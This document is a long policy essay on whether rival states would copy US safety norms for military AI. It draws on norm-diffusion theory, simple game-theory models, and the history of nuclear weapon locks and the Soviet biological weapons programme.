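# Would Russia and China copy a democracy's safety norms for military AI?

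## What the assumption says and how one state comes to copy another

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, pick out targets, draft battle plans and guide attack drones. Some of these systems are autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The United States has written rules on how its forces should build, test and supervise such systems, and in 2023 it began asking other governments to accept similar rules.

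Much of the argument over those rules concerns Russia and China. Some people believe that if the United States and its allies develop and use military AI safely, both rivals will eventually do the same. If that is true, care taken now makes both sides safer later. If not, a democracy that limits itself has to justify the limits by their benefits to its own forces and to the people those forces might harm.

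A norm is a shared expectation about how states ought to behave, whether or not it is written into law. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines it as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity" and notes that norms can be recognized by the explanations governments give when they depart from them. For example, Washington used to explain why it still needed landmines in South Korea, which it would have had no reason to do without a norm against mines. A safety norm concerns how a state builds, tests and supervises a weapon, such as a rule that a drone must pass certain tests before it goes to the front. It leaves the state free to own the weapon, unlike a treaty that bans the drone.

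### Who relies on the assumption, and who rejects it

In February 2023, at a conference in The Hague, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, Bonnie Jenkins, launched a non-binding American declaration on responsible military AI. "We invite all states to join us in implementing international norms," she said, according to Reuters' *US issues declaration on responsible use of AI in the military* (2023). A senior defence official had told reporters the day before that strong norms set early could be "helpful down the road for all states". The same official complained that neither China nor Russia had said publicly how it made sure its military AI worked safely, according to Defense One's *US Woos Other Nations for Military-AI Ethics Pact* (2023). In January 2024 Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official for emerging capabilities, said the norms were "things that all countries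 should be able to get behind", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD hoping to build international cooperation on responsible AI, autonomy* (2024). By then 51 countries had endorsed the declaration, but Russia and China had not.

None of these officials promised that Moscow or Beijing would follow. They said that everyone could and should, which is weaker.

The strong version of the argument comes from think tanks. Depp (2023), in *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral*, argues that the practices in the declaration also make a weapon effective, because a system that behaves in ways its makers did not intend is no use as a weapon. Jacob Stokes, Paul Scharre and Josh Wallin made the case again in late 2025 in Breaking Defense's *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards*. They argue that accidents with military AI are in nobody's interest, and that Washington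 can influence other armed forces by sharing its methods for checking that a system performs as designed. Taken together, these arguments imply that a rival only has to want weapons that work, notice how a careful military gets them, and feel confident that being careful will not leave it exposed, whether or not it admires American values.

In July 2023 Lieutenant General Richard Moore, the US Air Force's deputy chief of staff for plans and programs, wrote that the Air Force would not let AI act unless it could ensure that the information involved accorded with American values. He added that this was "not anticipated to be the position of any potential adversary". His reason was that the United States was a "Judeo-Christian society" with a moral compass, and not everybody had one. Moore made the statement to the Washington Post, whose story Stars and Stripes (2023) reprinted. In the same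 story, Mark Metcalf, a retired naval officer who has studied what the Chinese military publishes on AI, said that Chinese officers do think about these dilemmas, but in terms of the Communist Party's interests. He said a party that hands a weapon to an algorithm risks losing control of it. If Metcalf is right, China may want humans supervising its weapons for reasons unrelated to the American example.

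The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, gave a different reason for doubt in February 2026, at a summit in Spain where the United States and China both declined to sign a set of principles. He told Reuters that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but do not want to be the only ones with them (Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026). But he also said that the speed of Russia and China made work on responsible use more urgent.

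The United States had the same worry from the start. It and other powerful countries had been reluctant to accept legal limits on military AI for fear of being at a disadvantage against rivals, according to a Reuters report on the Hague conference carried by Lincoln Daily News, *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*. Charlie Dunlap, a retired Air Force major general and military lawyer whom Depp is answering, thought even the non-binding declaration went too far because it included restrictions that international law did not require.

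### Five premises

For an American example to make Russia or China safer, and for anyone to know that it had, five things have to be true:

1. The democracy adopts the safety norm and keeps it.
2. The rival can see that it does.
3. The rival then prefers restraint.
4. The rival is able to carry restraint out.
5. Others can tell whether it has.

People who argue about the assumption mostly argue about what the rival prefers. The other four premises deserve as much suspicion.

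A democracy's norms may not last, because a new administration can rewrite an order to the armed forces. The United States endorsed a modest text at the 2024 summit but stayed out of the 2026 one. Rivals also can't easily check whether a democracy follows its norms, since a satellite can count missile silos but can't show whether an army spent six months testing its targeting software or skipped the tests. Published American policy helps, though a suspicious reader in Beijing may take it for public relations.

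A state that is willing to follow a norm may still lack the ability, which is easy to overlook. *Introduction* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett 2006), the opening article of a journal issue on how free markets and democracy spread, cites a study of international labour treaties. Many countries ratified treaties that guaranteed welfare rights, but ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries. The others lacked the money, and the article does not attribute their failure to bad faith. An army without enough test ranges or engineers, or whose junior officers dare not report a failed trial, could sincerely accept a testing norm and still field weapons that it has barely tested.

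The last premise concerns verification, or how one state can tell whether another is following a norm. If a rival restrained itself in secret, the democracy's commanders would still plan for an opponent without limits and press for their own limits to be removed, so a failure to verify restraint abroad would weaken the norm at home. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, list verifiability as one of three conditions that help a norm spread, along with adoptability and enforceability. They acknowledge that military secrecy makes verification harder but doubt that it is decisive. Norway and the United Kingdom once ran a joint project on verifying the dismantling of a mock nuclear weapon, a subject at least as secret as software.

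The conclusion requires all five premises to hold. If each had an 80% chance of holding, and they were independent, all five would hold about a third of the time. They are not independent and nobody knows the true odds, but a person can find every premise plausible and still have reason to doubt the conclusion.

### Words, rules, practice

A state can copy a norm in words, in rules or in practice. It copies in words by saying it accepts the norm, and in rules by writing the norm into its own orders and law. It copies in practice by acting on the norm, for instance by holding back a weapon that the army wants but that has failed its tests.

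Governments often copy a norm only in words, because doing so takes little effort. Sweijs and Romansky describe "norm signalling", in which a state makes a show of adhering to a norm to improve its reputation or gain a seat in certain discussions, without changing its behaviour. Simmons and colleagues note that governments that Amnesty International criticises for abuses still sign human rights treaties. Words do have some value, because critics can quote them as promises. But a Chinese or Russian statement at a conference is evidence only of copying in words until there is an order or an action that matches it.

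The three do not always come in sequence either. An army may test its weapons thoroughly because it doesn't want them to fail, without ever mentioning norms. An observer who counts signatures will overlook that army and give credit to one that signed but did nothing.

### How a norm gets from one state to another

Finnemore and Sikkink describe a life cycle for norms. A norm emerges when committed people, such as Henry Dunant, the Genevan banker behind the Red Cross, persuade some governments to adopt it. If enough states do, the norm passes a tipping point and cascades, meaning other governments follow quickly under diplomatic praise and censure, even where nobody at home is asking for it. Eventually the norm becomes so ordinary that people stop debating it, as with the immunity of medics in war. Many norms never complete this cycle, but votes for women did. The first twenty states took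 more than eighty years, up to 1930, to adopt them, and some forty-eight others followed in the next twenty years.

As Finnemore and Sikkink read the evidence, a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of all states have adopted it. They add that some states are critical, meaning the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. Russia and China are plainly critical to a norm meant to make war between great powers less accident-prone. The American declaration had 51 endorsers in January 2024, a little over a quarter of the United Nations' 193 members. That was not hopelessly short of a third, but fifty smaller endorsers do not make up for the absence of Russia and China.

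Simmons and colleagues say diffusion occurs when earlier choices in other countries systematically influence a government's decision. Evidence for diffusion has to outweigh the default explanation that each government decided independently. They distinguish four mechanisms: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. For safety norms between military rivals, a slightly different list of five routes is more useful.

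Learning means that a government changes its beliefs after watching what happened to others. It works best when success is easy to see, but a safety norm succeeds when an accident doesn't happen, which is hard to see. Simmons and colleagues point out that policymakers also look at only a few striking cases and can draw the wrong lesson from them. An officer in Moscow who studies an American campaign, for example, may be impressed by its speed but not care about its test procedures.

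Transfer of technique is more deliberate. One state gives another a method or a device, as Stokes, Scharre and Wallin propose for testing methods. This can give the recipient the ability to be careful as well as the desire, if it trusts what it receives.

Under reciprocity, one state restrains itself on the condition, stated or implied, that the other does too. This depends on the first state's threat to end its restraint if the other doesn't match it, as well as on the example it sets.

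Pressure corresponds to coercion, in which a strong state changes a weaker one's incentives through loans, market access or force. It needs an imbalance of power, so it should work better on a small ally than on China. Concern for reputation applies more widely. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that governments conform to win legitimacy and esteem and to show that they belong, and they expect states insecure about their standing to adopt new norms most eagerly. Of the five routes, this one seems the most likely to produce public commitments that don't change a state's conduct.

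Competition, the mechanism missing from the redrawn list, mostly spreads looser rules. Simmons and colleagues have in mind taxes and financial regulation, where strict rules can survive while all competitors keep them, but once one government loosens its rules, the rest follow for fear of losing business. The same logic applies to weapons wherever a looser rule offers a military advantage. Lax rules can also spread by example, and a rival may find them easier to copy than strict ones.

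Analysts disagree about what kind of norm spreads best. Depp considers the American declaration's broad wording a strength because it makes it easy for many countries to agree. Finnemore and Sikkink report a line of research that finds clear and specific norms more effective. Both can be right if broad wording attracts signatures but specific wording does more to change what armies do.

### When an example changes the rival's choice

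Game theory can show exactly when an example should matter. Suppose each side can keep a safety norm or drop it. That gives four outcomes, which the rival ranks from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Oye (1985) sets out the usual orderings in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, which calls the assurance game "Stag Hunt". Harmony is the case in which restraint is better for the rival whatever the other side does.

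| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the norm | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Rival drops it, democracy keeps it | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both drop it | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Rival keeps it, democracy drops it | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a rival facing a careful democracy gets 4 by dropping the norm and 3 by keeping it. If the democracy is careless, the rival gets 2 by dropping the norm and 1 by keeping it. The rival therefore drops the norm in both cases, and the democracy's example affects only how well the rival does.

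In the harmony game, the rival keeps the norm whether or not the democracy does, so the democracy's example again makes no difference. By keeping the norm, the rival gets 4 instead of 2 if the democracy also keeps it, and 3 instead of 1 if the democracy doesn't.

The assurance game is the only one in which the rival's best choice depends on the democracy's. If the democracy keeps the norm, the rival prefers to keep it too (4 against 3). If the democracy drops it, the rival does better to drop it as well (2 against 1). The democracy's example works here by removing the rival's fear of being careful alone, so it has to be convincing. If the ranks are treated as amounts, which is a simplification, the rival should keep the norm once it thinks the democracy is more than 50 per cent likely to keep it. If being careful alone, the worst outcome, is made much worse (−3 instead of 1), the required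 confidence rises to 83 per cent. A democracy that revises its rules with every election would struggle to inspire that much confidence. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, working from the prisoner's dilemma, also finds that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does less harm and each side expects the other to cooperate.

This is a problem for the strong version of the assumption. If safe weapons are better weapons, as Depp argues, and the rival knows it, the game is harmony and the rival needs no example. Metcalf's point about party control has the same implication. The example matters only if the rival does not yet know that safe weapons are better.

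The exception is an example that teaches a state something about its own interests. A general staff might rank dropping the norm alone at 4 because it believes that testing only causes delay, then see well-tested American drones work while its own untested ones crash or hit its own troops. If it concludes that testing pays regardless of what anyone else does, its ranking changes from the prisoner's dilemma to harmony. If it concludes only that the lone advantage was smaller than it had thought, its ranking may match the assurance game, where it still has to trust the other side. Pressure and reputation can also change the ranking, but they require somebody to impose a penalty or express contempt, which a good example doesn't do on its own.

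Oye explains that reciprocity can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma when the two sides expect to keep meeting. Suppose the ranks are again treated as amounts and the game lasts ten rounds, though neither side knows in advance when it will end. A rival that always drops the norm collects 40 against a democracy that always keeps it. If the democracy instead keeps the norm in the first round and then copies the rival's last move, the same rival collects 4 in the first round and 2 in each of the other nine, for a total of 22. It would have collected 30 by always keeping the norm. So conditional restraint can work where unconditional restraint invites abuse. But each side must be able to tell when the other has cheated, and hidden software, as before, makes that difficult.

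Brekelmans's phrase does not show which game governments are in, because the fear of being the only one with limits is present in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. Only in the prisoner's dilemma is the rival tempted to drop the norm even if it is certain that the other side will keep it. The table applies whichever player is the democracy. With the labels swapped, it describes an American government deciding whether to match Chinese restraint.

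Oye relays advice from another political scientist, Harrison Wagner, that fits the historical record well. When two states cooperate, an observer should suspect harmony, in which neither is tempted to defect, before concluding that they overcame temptation. When they are in conflict, the observer should suspect deadlock, in which at least one of them prefers mutual defection to mutual restraint. So when a rival adopts a norm after a democracy has done so, the order of events alone proves little. It matters more whether the rival already had its own reasons to adopt the norm, and whether it kept to the norm when the democracy did not.

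## Locks on nuclear weapons: a safety technique offered to rivals

In the early 1960s the United States began fitting locks to some of its nuclear weapons, and American officials let the Soviet Union know about them. Soviet weapons later had locks too. This is an encouraging precedent for those who hope rivals will copy safety practices, because locks take no weapons away from either side and protect both from a launch that neither government ordered. But the United States refused to help China with the same device when China asked two decades later.

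### How the locks work and why Washington wanted them

A permissive action link (PAL) is a device in a nuclear weapon that keeps it from detonating until someone enters the right code. The earliest were three-digit combination locks. A four-digit version let two people each hold half the combination, so neither could arm the weapon alone. By the 1980s the newest electronic models used twelve-digit codes, and too many wrong guesses disabled the weapon.

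Engineers simply attached the early PALs to a weapon's circuits, and designers soon saw that a competent thief could wire around them without picking the lock. They moved the lock deep inside the weapon and gave some weapons a protective skin that ruins the mechanism if anybody cuts through it. These measures guard against deliberate misuse, while other devices guard against accidents. One such device is a sensor that keeps a missile warhead from arming until it detects the acceleration and free fall of a real flight.

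American officials worried first about their own allies. Around 1960 a team of inspectors toured NATO airfields and found German and Turkish aircraft ready for take-off, with foreign pilots in the cockpits and working American nuclear bombs on board. The only sign of American control was a young sentry with a carbine. The sentry at the German airfield told the inspectors that if the pilot took off without permission, he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

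President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, pressed for a crash programme to fit locks to nuclear weapons in Europe. The papers collected in The President and the Bomb's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (1962) show that Kennedy received a list of options in May 1962 and gave the order in June. He also told the Atomic Energy Commission to look urgently into more advanced devices.

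The armed forces resisted locks for a long time. They accepted them because locks let them scatter their weapons in a crisis, so that an enemy could not easily destroy or capture them, and still control their use. In 1974, when fighting broke out between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, the secretary of defence learned that many short-range American weapons still had no locks. Fitting the rest took two more years, so the United States, which invented the locks, took about fourteen years to carry out its own rule.

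### What the Soviet Union did with the idea

In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech at an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024), the fullest comparison of such cases, dates America's sharing of "basic" safety and security technology with Moscow to 1961 to 1963.

It is less clear when the Soviets adopted the technique. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, says only that blocking devices came "much later" than the arrangements of the 1950s. He adds that through most of the 1960s the Soviet leadership paid little attention to how it would command its strategic forces, which makes early and thorough adoption doubtful. The evidence is thin, since much of what outsiders know about Soviet nuclear operations comes from memoirs, interviews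 and semi-official histories.

By 1991 the Soviet Union had gone further than the United States, the country it was supposedly copying, in guarding its long-range nuclear weapons against unauthorized or accidental launch. Gennady Pavlov, a retired Soviet missile officer, and Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, said that all Soviet long-range weapons, on land and at sea, had electronic locks that only codes from the leadership could release, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). American submarines had no such locks on their missiles and relied on keys and procedures that involved most of the crew. Soviet missiles also carried explosive charges to destroy them after an accidental launch, which American missiles carried only on test flights.

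The most likely reason is that Moscow wanted tight control anyway. Podvig describes control over Soviet nuclear weapons as centralized from the start. In the first decade, the weapons industry, not the army, stored the bombs, and releasing them apparently took a joint decision by political and military leaders. Early missiles stood on duty without their warheads. In the second half of the 1960s, the Soviet Union began to keep missiles in silos with warheads installed and a military crew in charge, so it needed another safeguard against unauthorized launch. The engineers who then designed the new command system aimed to make such a launch about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. In peacetime, the system they built physically cannot carry out a launch order until the national leadership has sent a preliminary command.

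This looks like the harmony game, in which a state prefers restraint whatever its rival does. A party leadership that feared its own generals did not need an American example to see why locks were useful. At most, the Americans saved it some time by showing that such a device was practical. The Soviet arrangements did not depend on American locks staying in place, and the gaps in the American programme up to 1976 do not seem to have deterred Moscow.

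The locks also could not stop someone who held the codes, however well they were engineered. During the attempted coup of August 1991, three senior Soviet commanders agreed to disobey any launch order from the plotters. Blair found it "unsettling" that so much had depended on individual officers. That same week, the Soviet physicist Roald Sagdeyev told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the technology on the Soviet side came "from the Stone Age". He had urged the United States to send better computers. If he was right, Moscow wanted strict control of its weapons but lacked some of the equipment to do it well.

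### Passing on an idea and passing on know-how

The United States helped Britain, France, the Soviet Union and later Russia make their nuclear weapons safer, but withheld important techniques from China and Pakistan. Ding finds this puzzling because experienced nuclear states should be glad to help all others with safety. A nuclear accident in one country endangers others, especially since a government in a crisis may mistake it for an attack.

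Earlier explanations of why a country might withhold help with nuclear safety focus on the helper's fears. Assistance may look like approval of another country's bomb and so encourage others to build their own. The recipient may feel safe enough to take more risks, and politicians at home may punish a government that helps a rival. Ding accepts these motives but argues that the technology matters too. Some devices are so simple that a description is enough to copy them, and a competent engineer who hears that a bomb can have a combination lock can build the lock.

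More complex devices depend on tacit knowledge, which specialists learn by doing and can't fully write down. Scientists from the two countries have to work together for some time to pass it on. But a conversation about how to protect a warhead can easily turn into one about how to build it. Scientists need to know and trust each other before they can tell where to stop, and that trust comes from earlier cooperation. By the 1990s a modern PAL was one of these complex devices, because it sat inside the weapon and was designed to fit the parts around it.

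Ding tests the argument on four cases, using archives and interviews with senior participants.

| Recipient | Years | Technology | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared |

Hostility alone can't explain this pattern. The Soviet Union got help in 1962 and China did not in 1995, even though the Soviet Union was by far the more dangerous enemy. Russia and China are also a useful comparison because the technology was similar and the years overlapped, but Russian weapons scientists had extensive contacts with American ones that Chinese scientists lacked.

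Four cases are too few to rule out other explanations. None involves a simple technique that Washington refused to share, so they can't show what would have happened to such a technique. Russia also differed from China in more than its scientific contacts. After 1991, Washington had an unusually strong motive to help Russia because it feared that a collapsing state would lose control of its weapons and nuclear material.

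### What China asked for

Agnew, who had told the sentry to shoot the bomb, later directed Los Alamos. After leaving that job, he became the first Westerner to see Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, dates the visit to 1982 and writes that Agnew walked through the tunnels and took rock samples home for his former colleagues. The Chinese also asked him for help with PALs, but officials at the Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories, said the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. According to Hecker, Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

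The treaty was a weak reason to refuse. It forbids nuclear powers from helping countries without nuclear weapons make them, but it counts China, which tested its first bomb in 1964, as a nuclear power.

Siegfried Hecker, who ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, tried to reopen the subject. His account is firsthand, though he wanted cooperation to succeed. In 1994 he and his colleagues reported to Washington that China seemed to have designed its warheads for reliability and relied on careful handling to keep them safe. The designs apparently did not rule out a nuclear explosion if a warhead's conventional explosive accidentally went off at a single point. The Americans also guessed that Russia might by then have helped China with locks. That October, at the academy in Sichuan that designs China's warheads, Hecker's hosts said they were particularly interested in working together on safety built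 into the weapon itself, and he recommended doing so.

The State Department limited the programme to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material. Officials from six agencies supervised the scientists' contacts. Hecker writes that most of Washington was worried about Chinese spying and possible Chinese links to the nuclear and missile programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week at an institute in Beijing showing Chinese officials how to combine technologies into one system for guarding nuclear material. Hecker hoped that such work would build enough trust to return to the subject of weapons.

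In 1999 a House of Representatives committee under Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced warheads, and newspapers pointed to Los Alamos as the source. Congress and government agencies discouraged contact, and China broke off relations with the American weapons laboratories. When the two sides discussed resuming cooperation after 2003, the Chinese general in charge asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The American official responsible could get his colleagues in the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial".

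This partly supports Ding's argument, because the United States and China never had the long practical cooperation that complex devices require. But on Hecker's account the scientists were willing and quite candid with each other, and officials stopped them before they could find out how much they could safely share. The officials acted mainly out of fear of espionage and of Congress, which fits the older explanations at least as well as Ding's.

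Civilian nuclear cooperation went better. When Hecker toured a Beijing research institute in 1994, he found safety and security practices "lax or non-existent", and over some forty later visits he saw them change dramatically. American laboratories had trained Chinese specialists in accounting for nuclear material since 1984, and those specialists set up China's own system. Before the 2008 Olympics, the two countries improved physical protection at eleven facilities that held radioactive material. This copying took decades of visits, courses and joint projects. Hecker believes the benefits reached China's military sites through its civilian institutes, but he concedes that nobody on the American side knows how much the weapons complex adopted, because direct contact ended in 1999.

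China meanwhile improved its warheads without American help. It claimed that a test in July 1996 had shown its devices could use a less sensitive explosive, an important protection against accidents. Later it apparently modelled its whole method of maintaining warheads without test explosions on the American one, which it could study in open publications and through scientists who had trained in the West. Hecker thinks the Chinese cared more about how American laboratories worked than about particular secrets. A determined state can evidently acquire complex know-how without an official partner, but doing so took China most of thirty years, and what it chose to copy also made its arsenal stronger.

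Official cooperation has since declined on the civilian side as well. China and the United States opened a joint training centre for nuclear security in 2016, but by 2026 strategic competition had "derailed official engagement", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), a non-profit group. In July 2026 the group helped to bring Chinese and American experts together at the centre for two days of unofficial talks.

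### Pakistan and the case against sharing

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and over the next five years the United States withheld its more complex safety and security techniques from the country. American policymakers feared that firmer control over launches would lead Pakistan's leaders to keep their weapons at higher readiness, increasing the overall danger, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). Pakistanis, in turn, suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington turn their weapons off, and a country that can't inspect a rival's safety device has good reason to be wary of it.

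The fear that locks could lead a rival to keep its weapons at higher readiness is reasonable. The American military accepted tighter control because locks made it easier to disperse weapons, and a Pakistani general could reason the same way. But the Soviet Union put warheads on its missiles because it had acquired silos and missiles that could stand ready for long periods, apparently not because of locks. If a rival is about to raise its readiness anyway, everyone is better off with the weapons locked, but the objection is much stronger if the rival might otherwise keep its warheads in storage. Whether to share locks therefore depends on what the recipient would do without help, which is hard for outsiders to predict.

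The other danger is that explaining a safety device gives away the weapon's design. Chinese espionage made this a practical concern. In 1999, a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified information, including basic design information on a modern submarine-launched warhead, and had probably used it to inform its own designs. Hecker notes that the same panel advised against simply ending scientific contacts, because they could be valuable for safety and for command and control.

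Agnew thought the benefit outweighed the dangers. "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this," he said of PALs in a remark Ding quotes, and his examples of possible members included Iran. He was surely right about simple locks, since the idea behind them reveals almost nothing about the bomb. But sharing a modern lock requires deciding how much of the surrounding weapon to explain, and Ding argues that experienced partners can make that decision better than strangers.

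### Which parts of AI safety are like a lock

RAND compares PALs directly with AI. The United States may again want, for its own safety, to make a competitor's technology safer, but many techniques that make AI safer also make it more capable. For example, developers commonly train a model by having people rate its answers, which works as well for instilling Communist Party ideology as for instilling American values. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks can also help train it to carry them out. Research into the inner workings of models, meant to show that a system can be trusted, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who are short of advanced chips.

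The same worry about readiness applies to AI. Armed forces are more likely to use AI they can control, so better safety methods could make China a stronger opponent, or could lead it to deploy slightly safer but still unreliable systems where a failure might start a crisis. Chinese researchers will probably discover most of these methods on their own. RAND grants this but argues that even a few months' lead could matter.

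It therefore recommends that the two countries start with subjects such as risk management procedures, accident reporting, and agreed thresholds at which a system becomes a serious concern. The United States might also learn from China, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, which Washington was still only discussing.

These subjects resemble the simple lock. A government can understand from a sentence or two that armed forces should report failures, or that a person and not a machine should decide on a nuclear launch, and it can write its own version without learning any American secrets. Testing is closer to the modern PAL. Anyone can copy the rule that a drone must pass its trials before it goes to the front, but it is much harder to know how many trials are enough, or how to tell whether targeting software has learned to recognize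 tanks or only the test range where it saw them. Engineers learn this largely from their own failures, which their employers have good reasons to keep secret.

RAND and Ding draw somewhat different lessons from this history. RAND argues that prior contact between experts was important to success with the Soviet Union and that its absence held back cooperation with China and Pakistan. This fits Russia in the 1990s better than in 1962, when a description of the lock was apparently enough. If Ding is right, a rival needs little help with most of the subjects RAND considers safe, and discussing them may be useful mainly for introducing the experts to one another. Stokes, Scharre and Wallin propose that Washington share its methods for checking military AI, which is more demanding. A rival would gain most from those methods if engineers explained them in detail, and that takes the kind of working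 relationship that American and Chinese weapons scientists were only beginning to build when it ended in 1999.

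## Two weapons the United States gave up first: biological weapons in 1969 and short-range nuclear weapons in 1991

The United States kept its weapons when it told Moscow about nuclear locks, but it later gave up weapons twice without waiting for the Soviet Union to agree or asking for inspections. Richard Nixon ended the biological weapons programme in November 1969. The Soviet Union then signed a treaty against germ weapons but secretly built the world's largest programme to make them. George H. W. Bush withdrew most of the country's short-range nuclear weapons in September 1991, and the Soviet Union announced matching cuts within eight days.

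Giving up a weapon goes further than adopting a safety norm, which would leave the weapon in place. But both decisions test whether a rival follows an example of restraint, and both involved the United States and the Soviet Union.

### Nixon's decision and a treaty without inspectors

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons and limit its research to defence. He said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". His government had also concluded that they were not militarily useful. Germs drift with the wind and take days to make anyone ill, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so the armed forces lost little by giving up biological ones. The title of the formal order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), refers to a chemical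 "warfare program" but a biological "research program".

The United States did what Nixon had promised. It destroyed its biological weapons stocks in front of American and foreign journalists and turned former weapons buildings over to cancer researchers.

Britain, which had also given up its biological weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. The Soviet Union objected at first, because earlier talks had always treated biological and chemical weapons together, but it changed its position in 1971. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the two superpowers then negotiated the final wording and removed the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site inspection. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972 and in force from March 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons.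 A government that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

### What the Soviet Union built

Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas wrote the standard history of the Soviet biological weapons programme, largely from interviews with its former scientists. Because the military's files remain closed and the scientists lacked the clearance to know how the leadership reached its decisions, any account of Soviet motives is partly inference.

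Moscow had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s, but by the late 1960s the work was going badly. Many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made germ weapons unnecessary. Soviet biology was weak because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics in favour of the theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. One weapons scientist, Igor Domaradskij, recalled that the military command considered ending the programme. Nixon's announcement therefore came at a promising moment. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, thinks it may have strengthened the officers who saw no need for such weapons.

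They lost the argument, and at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme eventually included 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea, Leitenberg reports. Many of the sites belonged to Biopreparat, which passed as a civilian organization. At its peak the programme employed tens of thousands of people, according to the Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Seven or eight plants were ready to produce thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order, and by 1990 the military had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them.

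Two men were most responsible for the expansion. General Yefim Smirnov ran the military's biological weapons programme and believed in it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted biochemist who advised the Politburo, had learned that Western scientists were discovering how to alter genes, and he feared that Soviet biology would fall hopelessly behind. Several former colleagues told the two historians that he had no personal interest in weapons but used them to win money and influence. He supposedly remarked that nobody in the party's Central Committee would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The remark may be apocryphal, but it matches their accounts.

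In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and the wind carried them over residential districts and six villages beyond. At least 68 people died. Accidents like this are supposed to be in nobody's interest. Moscow responded by closing the plant and moving production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but it kept its biological weapons.

Western governments learned the full scale of the programme only after the director of one of its institutes defected to Britain in October 1989. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials raised it with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, but Politburo papers prove that he knew about it, Leitenberg writes. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992 under American pressure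 and promised to abolish it, but then left the officials who had run it in their jobs. An agreement with the United States and Britain that September was supposed to open military laboratories to visitors, but Russian negotiators stalled the talks until they ended in 1996. When Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014, three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders, and he could not say whether offensive work continued there.

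### Did Soviet leaders believe the Americans had stopped?

Better proof that the United States had given up biological weapons might have kept Moscow from expanding its own programme if Moscow thought Nixon was lying, but not if it already knew he was telling the truth.

Soviet officials did distrust the American renunciation. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons buildings that the government was converting for cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. All the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed recalled compulsory briefings in which the KGB told them that the United States was still developing germ weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some thought this was crude propaganda. The official theory was that the Americans had closed their military laboratories and moved the work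 to universities and companies, which a tour of an empty building could not disprove. Moscow was doing something similar itself through Biopreparat.

Neither the tour nor the briefings can show why the leadership decided as it did. Petrovsky visited months after the leadership had approved the expansion, and the scientists at the briefings had no say in that decision. Zilinskas is convinced that the heads of Soviet intelligence had enough raw information to know that the American programme was over, but thinks they may not have told the soldiers and officials below them. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped the generals get money for weapons they wanted.

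American agencies made the truth harder to establish. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Moscow false information about chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive germ programme. The White House and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), Raymond Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst, asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever".

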